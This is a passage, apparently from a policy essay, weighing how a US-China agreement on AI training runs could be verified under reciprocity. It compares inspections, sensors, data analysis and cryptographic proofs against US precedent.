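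Opponents can also argue that an agreement would slow only the side that complied with it. An American company would struggle to hide a forbidden training run from its own staff, who can talk to journalists and Congress, whereas a Chinese company might find it easier. Wagman accepts that slowing down alone would be too risky for either country, and adds that China has the same reason to worry about secret American work. She concludes that an agreement should make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides do better by complying.

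The risk that one side would honestly slow down while the other did not is a good argument against an agreement with weak checks, but stricter checks would reduce it. The risk of leaks is harder to address because stricter checks can increase it. American negotiators would therefore have to decide how much they were willing to reveal before demanding more from China.

### What does reciprocity rule out?

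| If Washington asked China for | It would have to accept | American precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | Chinese inspectors at any laboratory or military base | Withdrew this demand in 1987 |
| Escorted visits to declared sites | Chinese inspectors counting chips in Virginia | Accepted for missiles, chemicals and civilian nuclear sites |
| Recordings to analyse at home | Network traffic from American data centres going to Beijing | Bans the export of chemical samples |
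| A sealed monitoring device of its own | Chinese electronics beside American chips | Restricts Chinese equipment |
| Licences that could stop China's chips | A Chinese power to stop American chips | None |
| Proofs about models on public sale | Chinese officials checking proofs from American companies | None, but no inspector or device has to enter |

If the United States must accept whatever it demands of others, it cannot demand the measures that would give its inspectors the most confidence unless it greatly changes its own practice. It could still demand escorted visits, simple sensors that both sides have examined, analysis inside the host country and cryptographic proofs. Limited visits to suspect sites are a borderline case, because Washington sought them for START but the 1998 law would let a president refuse one at a chemical plant.

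American officials could find out what they would tolerate before they proposed anything to Beijing. If IFP's verifiable data centre were built, they could ask American specialists to act as Chinese inspectors there and try to smuggle out secret information.
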